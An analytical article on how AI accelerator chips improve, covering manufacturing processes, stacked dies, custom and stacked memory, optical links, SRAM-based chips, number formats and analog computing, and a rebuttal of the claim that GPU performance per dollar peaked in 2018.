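TSMC makes Rubin on a 3-nanometer process. Smaller transistors use less energy and leave room for more of them. TSMC compares each newer process with an older one:

| Change of process | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Transistor density |
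|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | up to 30% higher | 55% lower | 3 times (logic circuits) |
| N3E to N2P | 18% higher | 36% lower | 1.15 times (whole chip) |
| N2P to A16 | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | up to 1.1 times (whole chip) |
| N2 to A14 | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | over 1.2 times (logic circuits) |

A designer can take the extra speed, the power saving or some of each, but not both in full.

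On older chips, the power lines and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. TSMC's A16 process moves the power lines to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires and reduces voltage loss. Intel already ships chips built this way. TSMC aimed to have A16 ready for production in 2026, but in November it still had no revenue from the process, according to Sean's *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (2026). Peddie's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* (2026) reports that NVIDIA will use A16 for Feynman, its GPU generation planned for 2028. However, The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) says that NVIDIA has confirmed only stacked dies and custom memory for that generation.

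A processor moved from N3E to A16 would use 46% to 49% less power at the same speed, according to TSMC's figures. The saving would not apply to memory, which uses roughly 470 of Rubin's 1,800 watts. Rubin's total would fall to about 1,180 watts, a 1.5-fold gain in performance per watt, or 24% a year if the new chip arrives two years later. That is slightly more than the 17% to 20% a year that NVIDIA's GPUs achieved on 16-bit numbers from 2017 to 2026.

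The real gain will probably be smaller. By TSMC's figures, N7 has a 2.2-fold power advantage over N16, but in 2023 Dally attributed a gain of only about 2.5-fold to the whole move from 28 to 5 nanometers. If both figures held for GPUs, the other steps in that move would together have gained just 1.1-fold. According to the VLSI Symposium (2026), TSMC tested A16 on an ARM core, which is a general-purpose processor, so an AI chip may gain more or less.

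Newer manufacturing processes provide a repeatable gain, but it is slowing. Moving the power lines to the back of the chip works only once. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reported in November that designers can start work on A14, the next process, which is expected to offer 14% more speed or 23% less power than N2P. TSMC plans to start production in 2028.

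Density has slowed most. The two steps from N3E to A16 increase the number of transistors per unit of area by only about 27%, so each transistor would cost more if TSMC raised its price per unit of area by more than that. The next generation of chip-printing machines also has a maximum chip size of 429 square millimeters, down from 858. The Next Platform expects this to affect Feynman, which would then need more dies for the same total area.

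### Larger packages and stacked processors

In March 2026 NVIDIA planned to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra, a package with twice as many processor dies. The Next Platform gives the planned figures:

| | Rubin | Rubin Ultra, as planned in March 2026 | Gain per die or memory stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2 | 4 | |
| Sparse NVFP4 speed (quadrillion operations per second) | 50 | 100 | none |
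| Memory stacks | 8 | 16 | |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 19.2 | 32 | 17% lower |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 288 | about 1,000 | about 1.8-fold |

The doubled speed would have come entirely from doubling the silicon. Such a package can still be useful because it connects more arithmetic and memory with very fast links, but it does not make an operation cheaper. NVIDIA then reportedly went back to two dies because of manufacturing concerns (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). On these figures, that change reduces rack density but not performance per die.

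Feynman is meant to stack dies on top of each other. Vertical connections are shorter than wires across a package, so they can reduce the energy spent moving data, which is a large share of a chip's total. If data movement used 47% of the energy and stacking saved a third of that, the chip would use 16% less energy, a 1.19-fold gain in energy efficiency. The second layer of silicon still adds to the manufacturing cost.

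Heat is the main obstacle to stacking processor dies. A Rubin GPU gives off about one watt per square millimeter of processor, counting the heat of its memory. Stacking two such dies would push twice the heat through the same surface, and the lower die's heat would have to pass through the upper one. Chipmakers have not solved this for mass production, according to heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). So far they have stacked only cache (fast on-chip memory) on a large scale, as in AMD's desktop processors, because it gives off little heat.

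It is not clear which parts NVIDIA will stack. Heise and Peddie write that it will stack GPU dies. The Next Platform writes that NVIDIA may move only cache to the second layer, which would be easier and would still free space for arithmetic in the first. If cache took up a third of a die, moving it would make room for 1.5 times as many arithmetic units.

Stacking can be repeated, but with diminishing returns. A second layer doubles the silicon over a given area, a third adds 50% and a fourth 33%, and each one makes cooling harder. Most of the saving from shorter wires comes from adding the second layer.

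### Custom memory and memory on top of the processor

An HBM stack sits on a base die, which connects the memory chips to the processor. The memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, is normally on the processor. In 2026 NVIDIA announced NVHBM, which moves the controller into the base die, and said that its future GPUs will use the same technology. The first outside partner is Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, which has not named the chip that will use NVHBM (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*).

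NVIDIA claims up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E, the generation after Rubin's HBM4, and 15% less memory power. The circuits that connect the processor to the memory shrink by up to 67%, which frees space along the processor's crowded edge. NVIDIA's technical post gives two figures for the extra room for computing, 25% and 30%.

NVIDIA calculates that the power saving would let a one-gigawatt data center run up to 15,000 more accelerators of 2,000 watts each, a gain of only 3% over the 500,000 that a gigawatt supports. The extra bandwidth matters more. NVIDIA estimates that overall performance would be 30% higher, which is about the same size as the bandwidth increase. Moving the controller is a one-time gain on top of the normal improvement from one memory generation to the next.

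Power may already limit bandwidth more than the memory does. The Next Platform notes that the 16 memory stacks planned for Rubin Ultra could in theory have delivered 64 terabytes per second, twice what NVIDIA specified, and suspects that NVIDIA limited their speed because of power and heat. At the efficiency that Ma and Patterson estimate for HBM4, running the stacks at full speed would take about 1,560 watts for memory alone.

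#### Putting the memory directly on the processor

A more radical design removes the interposer and bonds memory chips onto the processor. Hybrid bonding joins the two with copper connections 3 micrometers apart, about 110,000 per square millimeter. According to *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026), this gives about ten times the bandwidth of HBM per unit of area and uses 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, 77% to 83% less than HBM. At that saving, the power that now delivers Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second could deliver 83 to 113, a large gain per watt that a larger package would not provide.

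The memory would sit on one of the hottest parts of the system, though, and DRAM needs to stay cool. *DeepStack* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated many such designs and found that a large share of the high-bandwidth ones exceeded the 85°C limit while generating text. Adding memory layers made it harder for heat to escape.

The Belgian research center imec simulated stacking HBM on top of a GPU. Halving the GPU's clock speed lowered the peak temperature from 120°C to below 100°C and slowed training by 28%, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures*. The package still did more work per unit of area than one with the memory beside the GPU, but that is little indication of its cost.

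Ma and Patterson suggest accepting a slower processor for generating text. The task needs little arithmetic per byte read from memory, so the chip could run at low voltage and clock speed and give off less heat. They also describe a simpler version, with computing circuits in the HBM base die, that has the same bandwidth as ordinary HBM but uses a half to a third of the power.

More bandwidth also takes more on-chip memory. A chip needs room for the data it has requested but not yet used, which equals the bandwidth multiplied by the delay. At a delay of 100 nanoseconds, a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second puts 1.9 megabytes in transit, and ten times the bandwidth puts 19 megabytes in transit. Mo and colleagues criticize earlier studies for leaving this out and so overestimating the speed of such chips.

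The short distance is a one-time gain, since memory cannot get closer than directly on top of the processor. The number of connections can still grow. Halving their spacing would fit four times as many into the same area, as long as the chip could get rid of the heat.

#### Flash memory for the weights

Ma and Patterson also propose stacking flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM. Each stack would hold about 512 gigabytes, against 48 for the HBM4 stack they compare it with, and would have the same read bandwidth. Two stacks could hold a trillion 8-bit weights. Flash wears out when it is rewritten often, and each read takes microseconds to start. It therefore suits weights, which do not change while a model runs, but not the cache of earlier tokens. The extra capacity would let a model run on fewer chips, but each chip would not read its memory faster.

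### Optical links

Electrical signals fade quickly in copper, so links between racks use light. Usually a plug-in module at the edge of a switch converts the signals. Co-packaged optics puts the converters in the same package as the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path and saves power. NVIDIA's first product with co-packaged optics is its Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch. NVIDIA claims it is five times as power-efficient as earlier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). These switches connect racks to each other, while the faster NVLink connections inside Rubin's racks remain copper.

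NVIDIA plans to extend co-packaged optics to its NVLink switches in 2028. That would allow scale-up domains of 576 or 1,152 GPUs instead of 72, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026).

A larger domain may speed up answers only slightly. Reading Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights takes 72 Rubin GPUs about 0.36 milliseconds, and would take 1,152 GPUs about 0.02. But Epoch AI's best fit to real systems includes a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, so the time per token would fall only from about 5.4 to 5.0 milliseconds. Larger domains would help more with models too large for one rack, or if designers also cut the fixed delay.

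Zhao and Liu expect a larger change from future optical links that use less than one picojoule per bit. At one picojoule per bit, moving all of Rubin's memory traffic over these links would take about 150 watts, so processors and memory could plausibly go in separate boxes. Operators could then change the ratio of processors to memory as workloads changed, instead of waiting for a new chip.

Switching to optical links is a one-time change, but GPU domains can keep growing afterwards. Each additional GPU still costs as much and draws as much power as the last, so performance per dollar improves only if the links keep the GPUs busier. Larger networks also need more layers of switches, which add delay.

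### Chips that hold the model in on-chip memory

Designers can also avoid slow memory by keeping the whole model on the processor chips. SRAM, the memory built from a chip's own transistors, is much faster than DRAM but needs far more area per bit. Groq and Cerebras, both founded about a decade ago, filled their chips with it. Cerebras makes one chip from an entire silicon wafer. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the SRAM and that both companies had to add external DRAM.

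NVIDIA bought Groq's technology for $20 billion in December 2025 and had the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 Groq chips, in full production by August 2026. NVIDIA lists 500 megabytes of SRAM per chip, with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. Each chip therefore has almost eight times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but about 1/14 of the GPU's FP8 speed.

Peddie, in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, cites an early test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which the rack generated 3,431 tokens per second running Gemma 4 31B with a prompt of 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA says this speed is four times that of the nearest alternative. At 3,431 tokens per second, an answer of 5,000 tokens takes 1.5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. The model's 31 billion weights, at 8 bits each, fit into 62 of the rack's 256 chips.

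A model with a trillion weights is another matter. The current Groq chip computes in FP8, and NVIDIA plans to add NVFP4 in 2027. Counting only the weights, and assuming that the 2027 chip has the same amount of SRAM, the model needs:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed in FP8 (1,000 gigabytes) | Chips needed in NVFP4 (563 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 | 0.5 gigabytes | 2,000 (8 racks) | 1,125 (5 racks) |
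| Rubin | 288 gigabytes | 4 | 2 |

The caches of earlier tokens need additional memory. At Kimi K2.6's 35 kilobytes per token, a user with 100,000 tokens of context would fill 7 more Groq chips, and 100 such users would fill 700. The rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory, which has plenty of room but is slower than SRAM.

Eight racks would have about 35 times the FP8 speed of four Rubin GPUs, so an operator would need many users or very high prices to pay for the racks. Peddie says cost and utilization are among the things that will become clear only with large-scale use.

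Memory speed no longer limits such a system. Each Groq chip can read its entire SRAM in 3.3 microseconds, while the system in the test took about 290 microseconds per token. Most of the remaining time is probably spent passing partial results between chips. Peddie gives the time for one transfer as A + N/B, where A is a fixed delay, N is the amount of data and B is the link's bandwidth. For small messages, A makes up most of the transfer time, so a faster link saves little.

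Groq reduces the fixed delay by scheduling data transfers in advance. Its compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions, sets the clock cycle in which each chip sends each piece of data, so the chips don't have to coordinate transfers while the model runs. They can also start sending the first part of a result before they have finished calculating the rest.

Replacing DRAM with SRAM is a one-time gain. Chip area limits the gain, because using more of it for SRAM leaves less for arithmetic.

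### Splitting the work between different chips

Because arithmetic limits prompt reading and memory limits text generation, a GPU that does both always has some expensive part idle. Operators can therefore give each phase to a different kind of chip. Peddie describes three ways of combining Rubin GPUs with the Groq rack:

- Rubin reads the prompt and sends its cache to the Groq chips, which write the answer.
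- Rubin handles attention and the caches, and the Groq chips handle the other layers, which need only weights.
- The Groq chips run a small model that guesses the next tokens, and Rubin checks the guesses with the large model.

The first arrangement needs one large transfer per turn. A cache for 100,000 tokens at 35 kilobytes each is 3.5 gigabytes, which would take about 18 milliseconds to send over a Rubin GPU's 1.6-terabit-per-second network connection. The second arrangement avoids storing caches in scarce SRAM, but the chips have to exchange data in every layer, so it needs low latency between them.

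NVIDIA claims that the combination produces 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as GPUs alone on models with a trillion parameters. This ratio depends on how fast each user receives tokens. Without speculative decoding, a GPU rack can give each user roughly 200 tokens per second, and beyond that speed the advantage of any faster system grows without limit. For users who can wait, GPUs already keep their arithmetic units busy by serving large batches, so splitting the work gains much less.

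The opposite approach is to build a cheap chip for reading prompts. Memory makes up about 63% of the component cost of AI chips, so a chip with the same capacity at half the price for memory would cost about 32% less in components. If prompts accounted for half of an operator's spending on chips, total chip spending would fall by 16%, a 1.19-fold gain per dollar. NVIDIA's version, the Rubin CPX, was missing from its roadmap in March 2026, six months after the company announced it. Zhao and Liu had cited the chip in January as evidence that inference would move to specialized chips.

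Splitting is a one-time gain because it removes idle capacity, which cannot fall below zero. It also creates a risk that an operator will own too many chips of one kind if users' prompts become longer or their answers shorter.

### Logarithmic numbers

A logarithmic format stores a number's sign and the logarithm of its magnitude. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their logarithms, which takes much less circuitry. For example, 2^1.25 × 2^0.5 = 2^1.75. Dally listed this idea first among the future directions in his 2023 talk.

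Each value in a logarithmic format is larger than the one before by the same percentage, so the relative rounding error is similar for small and large numbers. In the 8-bit version that Dally presented, with three bits for the fractional part of the logarithm, the step between values is about 9% and the worst rounding error is about 4%. An 8-bit integer format can be off by 33%, because 1.5 has to be rounded to 1 or 2.

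Integers are an easy target, however. The errors of floating-point formats, which follow from the gaps between their values, are much closer:

| Format | Bits, including the sign | Worst rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 8 | 33% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 6% |
| Logarithmic, 3 fractional bits | 8 | 4% |
| FP4, for values from 1 to 6 | 4 | 20% |
| Logarithmic, 1 fractional bit | 4 | 17% |

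A logarithmic format also has no zero unless it gives up one of its codes for it, and zeros are common in neural networks.

Addition is the hard part, because adding two logarithms multiplies the numbers they represent. To add products, a chip first has to convert each one back to an ordinary number. The whole part of the logarithm only shifts the bits, but the fractional part needs a table lookup. Dally's solution is to group the products by fractional part and do the lookups after summing each group. For example, to add 2^1.25, 2^3.25, 2^2.5 and 2^0.5, the chip computes (2 + 8) × 2^0.25 = 11.9 for the first two and (4 + 1) × 2^0.5 = 7.1 for the other two, for a total of 19.0. This takes two lookups, however many products are in each group.

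With this method, the chip still has to add all the products. In the short-format designs that Wong and colleagues tested, the adders take up more than half of the arithmetic units' area, so removing the multipliers would gain less than twofold. Shorter numbers therefore removed most of the reason to switch to logarithms.

NVIDIA applied for a patent on the method, but the test chip that Dally presented in the same talk used 4-bit integers with a scale for each short group of numbers. The chip reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100, and lost almost no accuracy on BERT, an early language model. The comparison favors the test chip because it was only 0.153 square millimeters, ran at its lowest voltage for this result and computed in 4 bits instead of 8. Logarithmic numbers would be a one-time gain in any case, since a chip can replace its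 multipliers with adders only once.

### Analog and in-memory computing

Analog chips do arithmetic with electrical currents. They store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which determines how easily current flows through it. When the chip applies a voltage that represents the input, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so the cell multiplies the input by the weight. The currents from many cells add up in a shared wire. The chip needs no multipliers or adders and doesn't have to fetch the weights, which in principle saves most of the energy that digital chips still use.

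Converting the result back to a digital number reduces accuracy. Suppose a wire adds up 256 products, each of two integers from 0 to 15. The total can reach 57,600, so an exact result takes 16 bits. An 8-bit converter distinguishes only 256 levels, about 225 apart, so its reading can be off by about half the largest possible product. More accurate converters use more power and chip area. Electrical noise and slow changes in the memory cells also add errors.

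IBM and others have built analog chips that came close to digital accuracy on small networks for recognizing images and speech. Large language models are harder because all the weights have to fit into the cells, as with SRAM. Attention also multiplies matrices that change with every token, which would require constantly rewriting the cells.

Digital processing-in-memory keeps exact arithmetic and puts small processors into the memory chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and the French company UPMEM have built such products. Ma and Patterson estimate that they provide 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. But each processor can access only 32 to 64 megabytes of memory, so software would have to cut a 563-gigabyte model into at least 8,800 pieces that rarely exchange data. Circuits made in a memory factory are also slower and use more power. Ma and Patterson therefore prefer to keep the processor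 on a separate die close to the memory. This provides only 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but the pieces can be about 1,000 times as large.

Both approaches shorten the path data travels, so their gains are one-time. Those gains could be large, but digital matrix units are already efficient enough that accuracy and software have mattered more.

### How well a 2023 list predicted 2026

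Dally's 2023 list of future directions is a useful test of how predictable these gains are, because NVIDIA's chief scientist knew what the company was working on. By the end of 2026, NVIDIA's GPUs had adopted about half of the items that are specific enough to check:

| Item on Dally's list | What NVIDIA's GPUs had by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic numbers | not adopted |
| A scale for each short group of numbers | Blackwell, 2024 |
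| Smaller numbers | FP4 on Blackwell, 2024 |
| Much cheaper math | only through smaller multipliers |
| Sparse activations | Rubin, 2026, mainly in attention |
| Keeping fewer than two of every four numbers | not adopted |
| 3D memory | HBM beside the processor, as before |
| Better manufacturing process | Rubin, 2026 |

Group scales and logarithmic numbers had both been described by 2021, but only group scales reached a product. Group scales worked with ordinary multipliers and used little extra energy, while logarithmic numbers would have required new arithmetic units throughout. Ideas that fit existing hardware seem much more likely to reach a product than ideas that require replacing it.

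Dally's list left out some of the largest gains. From the H100 to Rubin, peak speed rose 17.5-fold, from 2 quadrillion FP8 operations per second to 35 quadrillion in dense NVFP4. Shorter numbers account for a factor of two and the second die for another two. The remaining 4.4-fold came from better manufacturing, more and wider tensor cores, faster clocks and higher power. The second die and the wider cores, which both use more silicon, were not on the list. Neither were chips that hold a model in SRAM, which NVIDIA was selling three years later.

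Company roadmaps are not much more reliable. Within ten months of announcing the Rubin CPX, NVIDIA had removed it from its roadmap and reportedly dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra, both less than two years from their planned release. Feynman's stacked dies and optical NVLink switches are now about as far from their planned release.

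## The argument that AI chips have stopped improving

AI chips have not stopped improving. Their speed and the computing power a dollar buys have both kept rising since 2018, the year the best-known version of the claim puts the peak. But the claim is partly right about the sources of the gains, because changes to number formats and matrix units can add little more. If no other gains replace them, the world's computing power will grow more slowly unless buyers spend more.

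The claim comes from Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University who co-wrote *The case for 4-bit precision*. He made it in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), as part of a broader argument that AI will never be able to do everything people can.

### The argument step by step

Dettmers argues from physics that a chip must bring numbers together from distant places before it can compute with them. Smaller transistors make the computing much more efficient but help less with the fetching, because distance slows it down. For example, a processor's large caches use the same kind of memory cell as its small ones but are slower because they are farther from the arithmetic units. Dettmers writes that a chip with a peak of 10 quintillion operations per second would be easy to build, but that no memory could keep it supplied with data.

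The argument about GPUs then has six steps:

1. GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018.
2. Later gains came from features that designers could add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, HBM, the TMA (a unit that copies data into a GPU's cores while they do other work), 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers.
3. These features have run out. Dettmers's own research worked out which short formats are best, and chipmakers have adopted them.
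4. Only trade-offs remain. A new design can save memory and compute less efficiently, or compute faster and need more memory.
5. Improvements to whole racks, such as moving caches between GPUs more efficiently, still matter but will run out in 2026 or 2027.
6. Each equal step of AI progress takes exponentially more computing. Better GPUs used to cancel that cost and no longer do, so scaling (training with ever more computing power) has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

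Dettmers allows for two exceptions, better HBM and packaging that lowers the cost of chips, although HBM is also on the list of exhausted features.

### Performance per dollar since 2018

Price data contradict the claim that AI chips peaked in 2018. Epoch AI scores chips by computing per dollar, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. The A100, from 2020, scored 0.63 in early 2023, and the GB300 (Blackwell Ultra), from 2025, scores 2.33. The GB300's score is 3.7 times as high, a gain of about 30% a year over five years. Part of this gain comes from the GB300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the gain is about 2.5-fold, or 20% a year.

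A comparison with older chips gives a similar rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. Much of that gain came in a single year with the V100, whose tensor cores gave it 6.7 times the P100's bit-operations per second. If the V100 cost the same as the P100, the GB300 is about 5.5 times as cost-effective as the V100, a gain of 24% a year. A higher V100 price would make that gain larger.

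Gains in computing per dollar did slow from 2020 to 2024, though, and someone who looked only at those years could reasonably have concluded that GPUs had stalled. At its 2023 price, the H100 offered only 27% more computing per dollar than the three-year-old A100. Average computing per dollar across all chips sold also barely rose until mid-2024, when Blackwell began to replace the H100.

Rubin's effect on the average is not known yet. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra in 16 bits, 2.3 times in NVFP4 and 3.5 times in FP8. A developer who uses FP8 therefore gets more computing per dollar from Rubin unless it costs at least 3.5 times as much as Blackwell Ultra.

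### Which gains were one-off

Half of the features on Dettmers's list are older than the supposed peak, so the list can't explain most of the improvement since then. NVIDIA's GPUs got 16-bit arithmetic and HBM in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. Rubin is 32 times as fast as the V100 on 16-bit numbers, and the TMA and the 8-bit and 4-bit formats don't raise peak 16-bit speed. That gain came from more and wider tensor cores, newer manufacturing processes, a second die and more power.

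Dettmers has a stronger case once the cost of silicon and power is counted. Speed per watt on 16-bit numbers has risen little since the H100, and only developers who moved to 8 bits have seen a large gain.

Number formats and matrix instructions are one-time gains, as Dettmers says, but HBM has gained bandwidth in every generation.

Chip designers have little left to gain from shorter numbers in arithmetic, since a 2-bit parameter has less than half the value it would need to break even. Developers still have gains to make because they are years behind in using the formats that chips already support. New number formats have taken three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, 4-bit arithmetic, which reached NVIDIA's GPUs in 2024, would become common in 2027 or 2028.

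One of NVIDIA's training runs shows how much of that gain developers have yet to use. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* describes a mixture-of-experts model that NVIDIA trained on 6,144 Blackwell GPUs, using a mix of NVFP4, FP8 and BF16. The engineers switched the whole run to BF16 several times while debugging. Blackwell's peak is four times as high in NVFP4 as in BF16, but each GPU did roughly the same number of operations per second either way, so something other than arithmetic was limiting the run.

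Dettmers's claim that only trade-offs remain is right about number formats but not about chips as a whole. Rubin's 3-bit weights save memory but don't speed up arithmetic, and models with 1-bit weights need more weights and therefore more arithmetic. But Rubin also raised FP8 speed 3.5-fold over Blackwell Ultra and more than doubled memory bandwidth, without using a shorter format. The physical argument behind the claim still holds, because arithmetic sped up more than memory bandwidth did.

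### Gains from whole racks

The evidence on racks is mixed. Going from 8 linked GPUs to 72 was a large one-time gain, and Rubin racks still link 72. NVIDIA plans the next large increase for 2028, after Dettmers's deadline, and that increase may speed up answers only slightly.

Measured performance has risen faster than specifications, however. SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on racks of both Blackwell generations. The Blackwell Ultra rack reached up to 2.83 times the throughput of the older one, a gain SemiAnalysis attributes to the newer GPUs' 50% larger memory. The 2.83 figure comes from the most favorable operating point, so the typical gain is smaller.

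Training shows a similar gap. NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, at 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU on a Blackwell Ultra system, up from 606 trillion in its earlier result on Blackwell. NVIDIA presents this as an almost threefold gain in one generation, but the newer GPU has the same memory bandwidth and link speed, and its peak speed is higher only at 4-bit precision, by 50%. The new hardware therefore accounts for at most a factor of 1.5 in the 2.7-fold gain. The remaining factor of at least 1.8 probably comes mostly from software. Software alone made training 1.5 times as fast on the same Blackwell Ultra hardware within six months.

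Some software gains are much larger, but they mostly come from catching up with faster software. NVIDIA sped up training in JAX, Google's programming framework, almost 10-fold in six months, to 1,025 trillion operations per second per GPU. That was still only 62% of the speed of NVIDIA's own software.

### Unused capacity

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers a week later. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego and leads the low-level GPU programming team at the cloud company Together AI. According to the company's summary of his reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), Fu accepts that hardware has limits but argues that today's systems are nowhere near them. Leading training runs, such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, reach only about 20% of peak speed, and trained models often run at less than 10%. Today's models were also trained on older chips, so they don't yet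 reflect the newest ones.

Dettmers and Fu debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data between memory and processor, while Fu stressed better software.

Going from 20% of peak to 100% would make training five times as fast, but it could happen only once. Spread over five years, the gain would be 38% a year, and then it would end. Fu is therefore arguing that another one-time gain remains, not that chips will keep improving. His reply is still a good answer to the prediction that progress will end within a year or two.

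The 20% figure depends on which peak speed a run is compared with. As Nesov points out, Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 H100s and reached 390 trillion operations per second per GPU. That is 20% of the H100's peak in FP8 but 39% of its peak in BF16. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists published figures for several large runs and one early single-GPU test:

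| Model or training software | Year | Accelerators | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (NVIDIA) | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% (BF16 peak) |

The shares differ by less than a factor of two over six years and show no clear upward trend, so utilization has contributed little to the growth of computing power so far. The comment's explanation is that clusters kept growing, and engineers' improvements mostly went into offsetting the extra communication.

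Measuring against the FP8 peak makes the room for improvement look twice as large, but the extra room is the gain from 8-bit numbers, which Dettmers has already counted. The same would happen with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA's record of 1,648 trillion operations per second is 66% of Blackwell Ultra's peak in BF16, 33% in FP8 and 11% in NVFP4. Multiplying the gain from shorter formats by the gain from using more of the shortest format's peak counts part of the improvement twice.

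### What keeps chips below their peak

NVIDIA's engineers found that training jobs on several of the company's large clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks. They consider 35% to 50% healthy. A separate sample of 608 jobs on H100s in 2025 averaged 25%. These measurements cover ordinary research jobs as well as large runs, and the jobs fell short for varying reasons.

Power and heat are one reason chips fall short of their peak performance. The peak is calculated at a chip's maximum clock speed, but the chip slows down when it draws too much power or gets too hot. In one NVIDIA test, an H100 running only large matrix multiplications averaged 1,352 megahertz, while its tensor cores can run at 1,830. The slower clock alone put the chip about a quarter below its peak. In another test, a Blackwell GPU running only matrix multiplication reached about 55% of its peak, even though it had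 no other chips to wait for.

GPU programs also waste some arithmetic because they cut matrices into tiles of fixed size and fill the incomplete tiles with zeros. This adds an average of 2% to 3% to the arithmetic for large matrices that fit the tiles well, and about 5% for others. For matrices with fewer than 512 rows, it can add more than 50%.

Communication matters most in large mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and the sub-networks that process a token may be on other GPUs. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends every token's data to the GPUs that hold its sub-networks and collects the results, in both the forward and the backward pass. If these transfers take longer than the arithmetic they overlap with, the tensor cores are idle until the transfers finish.

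Simple mistakes can reduce utilization even more. In a training run for a robot model on 256 H100s, engineers left a debugging option on, which added a check between GPUs to every exchange of data. Turning it off made utilization 2.5 times as high. Mistakes also affect measurements of utilization. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% of peak because it overestimated how much arithmetic the model needed, and the corrected figure was 18%.

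Better software can fix mistakes and shorten waits, but it can't remove the power limit. If 55% utilization is a realistic ceiling, a run at 20% could become at most 2.75 times as fast. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the practical maximum at 80% to 85%, which would allow a speedup of 4 to 4.25 times.

When models run at less than 10% of peak, much of the unused capacity is out of reach because memory often limits text generation. The systems in Epoch AI's tests already reached about 30% of peak memory bandwidth and 65% of peak arithmetic speed. With the same model and number of users, perfect software could therefore make generation at most about 3.3 times as fast where memory is the limit, and 1.5 times as fast where arithmetic is. Larger gains need methods that change the balance between memory use and arithmetic, such as speculative decoding or larger batches.

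### Older chips behind today's models

Fu's point about older chips is about timing. If chips stopped improving today, models would still get better for a while as developers trained on hardware already on sale. Rubin has only begun to ship, so most models trained on it are still to come. But this effect is temporary, because the next few years of models would be drawing on chip improvements from the last few years.

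The delay also seems to have little to do with developers holding on to old chips. Lockwood (2026), who spent a year supporting the training of a very large model at Microsoft, reports in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that the largest runs took place on some of the first GPUs off the production line, before anyone had thoroughly tested them. Most of the delay probably comes from the time it takes to build a cluster, make new hardware work reliably, train the model and release it.

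### New gains in place of old ones

A broader objection to Dettmers is that the trend need not end even though each gain runs out. Hardware has progressed through a series of such gains. When smaller transistors stopped allowing lower voltages around 2004, designers turned to chips that do more calculations at once. HBM4 doubled the number of pins when it became hard to make each pin faster. Rubin got much of its extra speed from wider tensor cores instead of lower precision.

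To sustain the trend, new gains have to arrive as fast as old ones end and be as large. If they arrive more slowly or are smaller, improvement can slow sharply without stopping. If a new source of improvement arrives every two years and doubles chip speed, chips get 41% faster each year. If a new source takes four years to arrive, the rate falls to 19%. If new sources still arrive every two years but each increases speed only 1.5-fold, the rate is 22%.

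Dettmers anticipates the objection and agrees that a field can escape diminishing returns by turning to a new, independent problem, giving the one-off GPU features as an example. But he argues that each new problem soon brings diminishing returns too, and that ideas in a mature field tend to be variations on earlier ones. This is a reason to expect later gains to be smaller or rarer. It doesn't show how many independent problems remain, and the argument holds only if that number is close to zero.

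A list of today's candidates for future gains can't settle whether AI chips have stopped improving. It may be short only because it leaves out ideas nobody has had yet. Dally's 2023 list, for example, omitted some of the largest gains of the next three years. Even a long list doesn't guarantee continued improvement, because many candidates fail or come late, and those that succeed may add too little. Optical links and stacked memory could both reach the market and still add less per year than lower precision did.

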